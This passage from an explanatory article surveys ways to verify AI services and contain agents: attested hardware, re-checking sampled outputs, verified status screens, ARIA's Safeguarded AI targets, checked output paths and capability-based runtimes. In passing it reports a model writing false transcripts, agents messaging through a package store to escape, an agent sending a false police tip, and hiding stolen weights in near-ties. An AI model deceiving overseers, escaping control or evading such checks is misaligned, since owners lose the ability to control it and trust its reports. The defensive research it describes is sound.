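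Meta and Google followed in 2025. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses the protected modes of AMD and Nvidia chips, and Google's Private AI Compute runs on Google's own AI chips. Smaller firms such as Tinfoil offer attested servers for models with public weights. Users of these models can compare *w* with the hash of the published file, but for a secret model a matching hash shows only that the model is the same one as before. All these services depend on hardware keys, and attackers have sometimes extracted such keys from other products.

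### Re-running a sample of the outputs

A customer can also check an AI service without trusting its hardware, by running the declared model on another machine and comparing the results. The exact claim is statistical:

if more than a fraction *f* of the outputs did not come from the declared model, the check will discover this with probability at least *q*.

This is difficult because a model often gives different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A busy server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines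 Lab sent one question to a model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. Rewritten routines made all 1,000 answers identical, but slowed one test from 26 to 42 seconds.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found a way to tolerate the differences. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible token a score, and the server then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. In their method, Token-DiFR, the server must generate this noise from an agreed seed, a number that lets anyone recompute the noise. The checker runs its own copy of the model on the server's text and calculates the noisy scores at each position. If the checker's best token has a score of 9.41 and the server chose one with 9.40, rounding explains the difference, but if the server chose one with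 6.20, something else probably happened. Checking also takes less computing time than generating, because the checker already has the full text and can process all positions at once.

The published error rates are low:

- Token-DiFR detected a common shortcut, in which the provider stores the weights with only 4 bits each, from 300 tokens of output. A randomly chosen altered sample looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9 per cent of the time.
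- TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, has the server store a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It made no errors in their tests, which included changed models, changed prompts and reduced precision.

Providers sometimes serve something different from the released model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. For 11 of them, the outputs followed a measurably different distribution.

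Suppose the checker re-runs *k* randomly chosen outputs and recognises every wrong one. If a fraction *f* of all outputs is wrong, the chance of missing them all is:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *f* = 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and the verifier re-runs *k* = 300 at random, the chance of missing every wrong output is about 5 per cent. If only one output in a million is wrong, the same confidence takes about 3 million re-runs. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but unlikely to catch a single falsified answer.

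A more careful cheat can hide a message inside the tolerance by encoding it in near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who uses this method to smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre. On a model with 30 billion weights, their check had a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent and cut the attacker's capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of the original, so a theft that would have taken a month would take more than 16 years.

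The checker needs a copy of the weights and a trusted computer, so for secret models the customer has to rely on an auditor. A successful check also doesn't show what else the server was running. It would not have exposed the false transcripts that METR found after the July incident, because the model had written them. They were deceptive because they didn't match what the machine did.

### A separate device for the status screen

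The owner can avoid the graphics driver, one of the biggest obstacles on the machine built on seL4, by giving the status screen its own small computer. The AI's machine can send reports to this device but cannot run anything on it. The claim would be:

for every sequence of messages that the AI's machine sends, the screen shows the latest valid report, or a warning if that report is older than the delay *d*.

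A report is valid if its signature is correct and it answers the device's latest random challenge. The proof only has to cover a program that reads a message, checks a signature and draws some text. It does not require a model of the AI's machine.

Engineers have built devices with similar purposes. A hardware wallet for cryptocurrency has its own screen, so that malware on the owner's computer cannot change what the owner sees before approving a payment. Australian researchers built the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, which uses separate hardware to combine the displays of several computers with different secrecy levels on one monitor. In 2018, Murray and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that a model of its control software does not leak information between those computers.

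No one appears to have built a verified status screen for an AI server, but the parts are within reach. In 2024, Athalye and colleagues verified a small key-holding device with 2,300 lines of software. At the xv6 project's rate of $17 a line, proofs for a program of that size would cost about $39,000. A driver for a simple text display and a proof about the device's circuits would add to the cost.

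Users would still have to trust how the device was made, its signature scheme and, above all, the reports it receives. If the AI's machine signs a false list of programs, a correctly working device will still display it.

People must also be able to understand the display. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after altering the web page on which employees reviewed a transfer. The employees approved the transfer with hardware wallets, which did not show it in a form that a person could easily interpret. A status screen full of unfamiliar hashes could fail in the same way.

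### ARIA changes course

The two harder goals are example targets of Safeguarded AI, the British research programme that grew out of Dalrymple's plan. The programme has changed considerably since he launched it. It originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper" could let AI manage things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the specialised machine learning this required.

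In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped that competition shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. He concluded that general-purpose AI would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He had come to think he would probably select no team. When he told a colleague this, the colleague suggested stopping, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

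Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration had become a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires and now often communicate over the internet. He wanted to secure those connections, partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology than in the physical industries.

Nora Ammann then took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis for the programme, Ammann moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The original programme had aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, so she gave up some of that political ambition and concentrated on making society more resilient. According to the programme's own account, events had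 also disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

So the programme's applications have moved towards what Roger called "easy mode". The programme attributes this change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed attempt to model the physical world, and its theoretical work still covers physical systems. But the cancelled demonstrations would have tested the more ambitious part of the plan.

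The call from Dalrymple's former programme, also from May 2026, includes six example targets.

| Target | What a proof would show | What it would leave aside |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for WireGuard, a system for private networks | Only authorised devices can learn about and reach the machines that the policy allows | The encrypted connection itself, and how people obtain their identities |
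| SSH server, used for remote logins | The server rejects malformed input and opens a session only for an authorised user | The cryptography and the operating system |
| TLS server, used for secure web connections | Attackers cannot impersonate the server or force it to use weak settings | The cryptography, the operating system and the hardware |
| Output path for an AI service | Every output passes through the declared checks | Whether the checks are right |
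| Proof checker | Every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms | The tools and AI systems that search for proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the rights it holds | Whether the agent uses those rights well |

Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack and one week of review. The independent red team can watch the builders' work throughout the six weeks, so it doesn't start the attack week from scratch. At the end of a cycle, the builders choose a new target based on what went wrong and what AI can do by then. They must publish all specifications and proofs, though they may keep the software private. The design is sensible because the red team can attack the specification and the assumptions, where most defects in verified systems have turned up.

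ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, slightly more than it had planned in the call. It says their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further round, announced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due a month later.

Any team that started on 1 September as planned will have had one week of attacks, in mid-October, and will be near the end of its second building phase in early December. The programme page lists no results yet. Useful evidence should arrive during 2027, since the projects run until the end of November that year.

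### A path that every output must take

Suppose an AI service has three checks: one looks for confidential data, one for malicious code and one for forbidden tool calls. ARIA's call proposes a proof of the following claim:

for every output *o* that leaves the system, each declared check accepted *o*, in the declared order, before *o* left.

Outputs here include text, tool calls and commands to machines. What the owner would like to know is something stronger:

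for every output *o* that leaves the system, *o* is harmless.

It is much easier to prove that every output is checked than that every check is right. A small program could handle the outputs like this:

1. Copy the output into memory that the AI cannot write to.
2. Run the three checks on the copy, and stop if any of them refuses.
3. Send the copy.

The proof has to show that no other part of the system can send anything, that the steps always happen in this order, and that nothing alters the copy between checking and sending. It would hold for any procedures that return "accept" or "refuse", even coin tosses, so it doesn't require analyzing how the three checks work.

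To prove that a check is right, someone first has to define "harmful" exactly. This may be possible for calls to a fixed list of tools. For malicious code, Rice's theorem implies that a check that catches every case must also reject some harmless programs. If the check is a neural network, as many content filters are, the proof would also have to cover its weights.

Harmful outputs can get through even if every output is checked. If a filter misses one harmful output in 1,000, an AI that makes 5,000 attempts will get five through on average. Three such filters together would miss only one in a billion if their mistakes were independent. But if all three miss the same outputs, they are no better than one filter.

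Even so, the easier proof is useful. If engineers have it and also prove that one check accepts only outputs with a certain property, then everything leaving the system has that property. They can also replace a weak check with a better one without redoing the proof about the path.

An output needs to be defined carefully. Many services send text to the user one token at a time. Checking each token separately may approve every piece of a message that would have been rejected as a whole, but checking only the complete message makes the user wait for it. The definition should also include network traffic that nobody thought of as output. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left one another messages in a package store and escaped through it, so a path that covered only their text and ordinary tool calls would have missed both the messages and the escape.

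Products such as NeMo Guardrails already run chains of checks, but without a proof that nothing can bypass them. Recent progress suggests that such a proof is feasible. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A program that only copies, checks and sends could be smaller than many libraries. It is harder to show that the rest of the system cannot send anything out by another route, which on ordinary Linux again depends on the whole kernel.

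### A runtime that limits a compromised agent

The most ambitious of these goals assumes that an attacker, or the agent's own behaviour, has already turned the agent against its owner. The runtime, the software in which the agent's programs run, must then keep this property:

for everything the agent tries, each effect on a file, tool, network address or part of the screen uses a right that somebody gave to the agent.

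Most software relies on what security researchers call ambient authority. A Python script, for example, can normally open any file its user can open, simply by naming it. In the runtime that ARIA's call describes, the script would need a capability for each file. An agent can pass on a capability or a weaker version of it, such as one that allows reading but not writing.

Suppose agent A is allowed to read a file of expenses and write to a folder of charts. It starts a helper, B, and gives B only the right to write one chart. If a malicious instruction takes over B, B can spoil that chart but cannot read the expenses unless A sends them.

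That exception shows why the owner needs a diagram of all the rights, including the right to send messages. Suppose a third agent, C, may send email, and A may send messages to C. Then the expenses can leave the company by the route:

expenses → A → C → internet.

The owner can find this route in the diagram without knowing how the agents will behave. Removing A's right to contact C closes the route. If all the agents can exchange messages freely, the owner has to assume that each can use the rights of all the others. OpenAI's agents were close to that situation in July, when they shared a message board and a password. A password is a poor substitute for a capability because anyone who learns it can use it.

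Capabilities can't stop an agent from misusing a right it needs, but narrower rights could prevent some accidents. If Claude had been able to fetch web pages but not submit forms, it probably could not have sent the false tip to Philadelphia's police. But some websites accept data through ordinary page requests, so this distinction is not completely reliable.

seL4 already provides capabilities with strong proofs, and existing tools can describe which component of an seL4 system holds which rights. What is missing, according to the call, is a small verified component on top that hands out rights to an agent's tools, files, network connections and areas of the screen. Each tool is a difficulty of its own. A capability to "query the customer database" is only as narrow as the database makes it, and the database is usually a large program without a proof. A further step would be a programming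 language for the agent's own code in which a program can use only what it receives.

### The nearest combination

The server with a single job and the separate status screen together come closest to the display guarantee. If the server can never run anything except one program *P*, the set of running programs is the same at every moment:

for every input sequence *a* and every time *t*, Run(*a*, *t*) = {*P*}.

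The screen then only has to show *P*'s hash and the hash of the weights, and never has to keep up with changes. The AI also has very little access to the machine, because on a server without tools it can only choose the next token, a whole number below about 300,000. A proof that the program handles every such number correctly is far easier than a proof about every command an agent could give to Linux. The proof would also have to cover the users' requests, which may be hostile.

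A bare version of *P* can be small. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program of about 700 lines of C that runs models from the Llama 2 family. At $17 a line, proofs about it would cost around $12,000, and CompCert could compile it. But it runs on an ordinary processor and is far too slow to compete with commercial services. Those use graphics processors, whose drivers and compilers have not been proved correct. Recomputing a sample of a fast server's outputs would give some independent evidence that the declared model produced them, even if someone had stolen the key that signs the server's reports.

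How much the screen can truthfully show depends on the work that the owner wants done.

| Work | What the owner would combine | What the screen could show | Main gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, or writing text, code and proofs for others to use | Single-purpose server and separate screen | The serving program and the weights | No proof about fast serving software |
| Using a fixed set of tools, such as a booking system | The same, with a verified output path | Also the checks that every tool call must pass | No proof that nothing bypasses the path |
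| Writing and running new scripts | The same, with a second machine that runs the scripts in a verified runtime | Also each script's hash and rights | No proof about the launcher, the interpreter or the runtime |
| Installing ordinary Linux packages | Linux in a confined compartment | Only the copy of Linux that started there | No proof about the Linux kernel |

The work in the top row is more valuable than it may seem, because it includes writing verified software. An AI on such a server could write a program and its proof, and a checker on another machine could examine them before anyone ran the program.

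The owner of the agent that writes a new program every minute would need the runtime. The rights shown on the screen would then be much more useful than the hashes, because an owner can understand "may read expenses.csv and write to the charts folder" at a glance.
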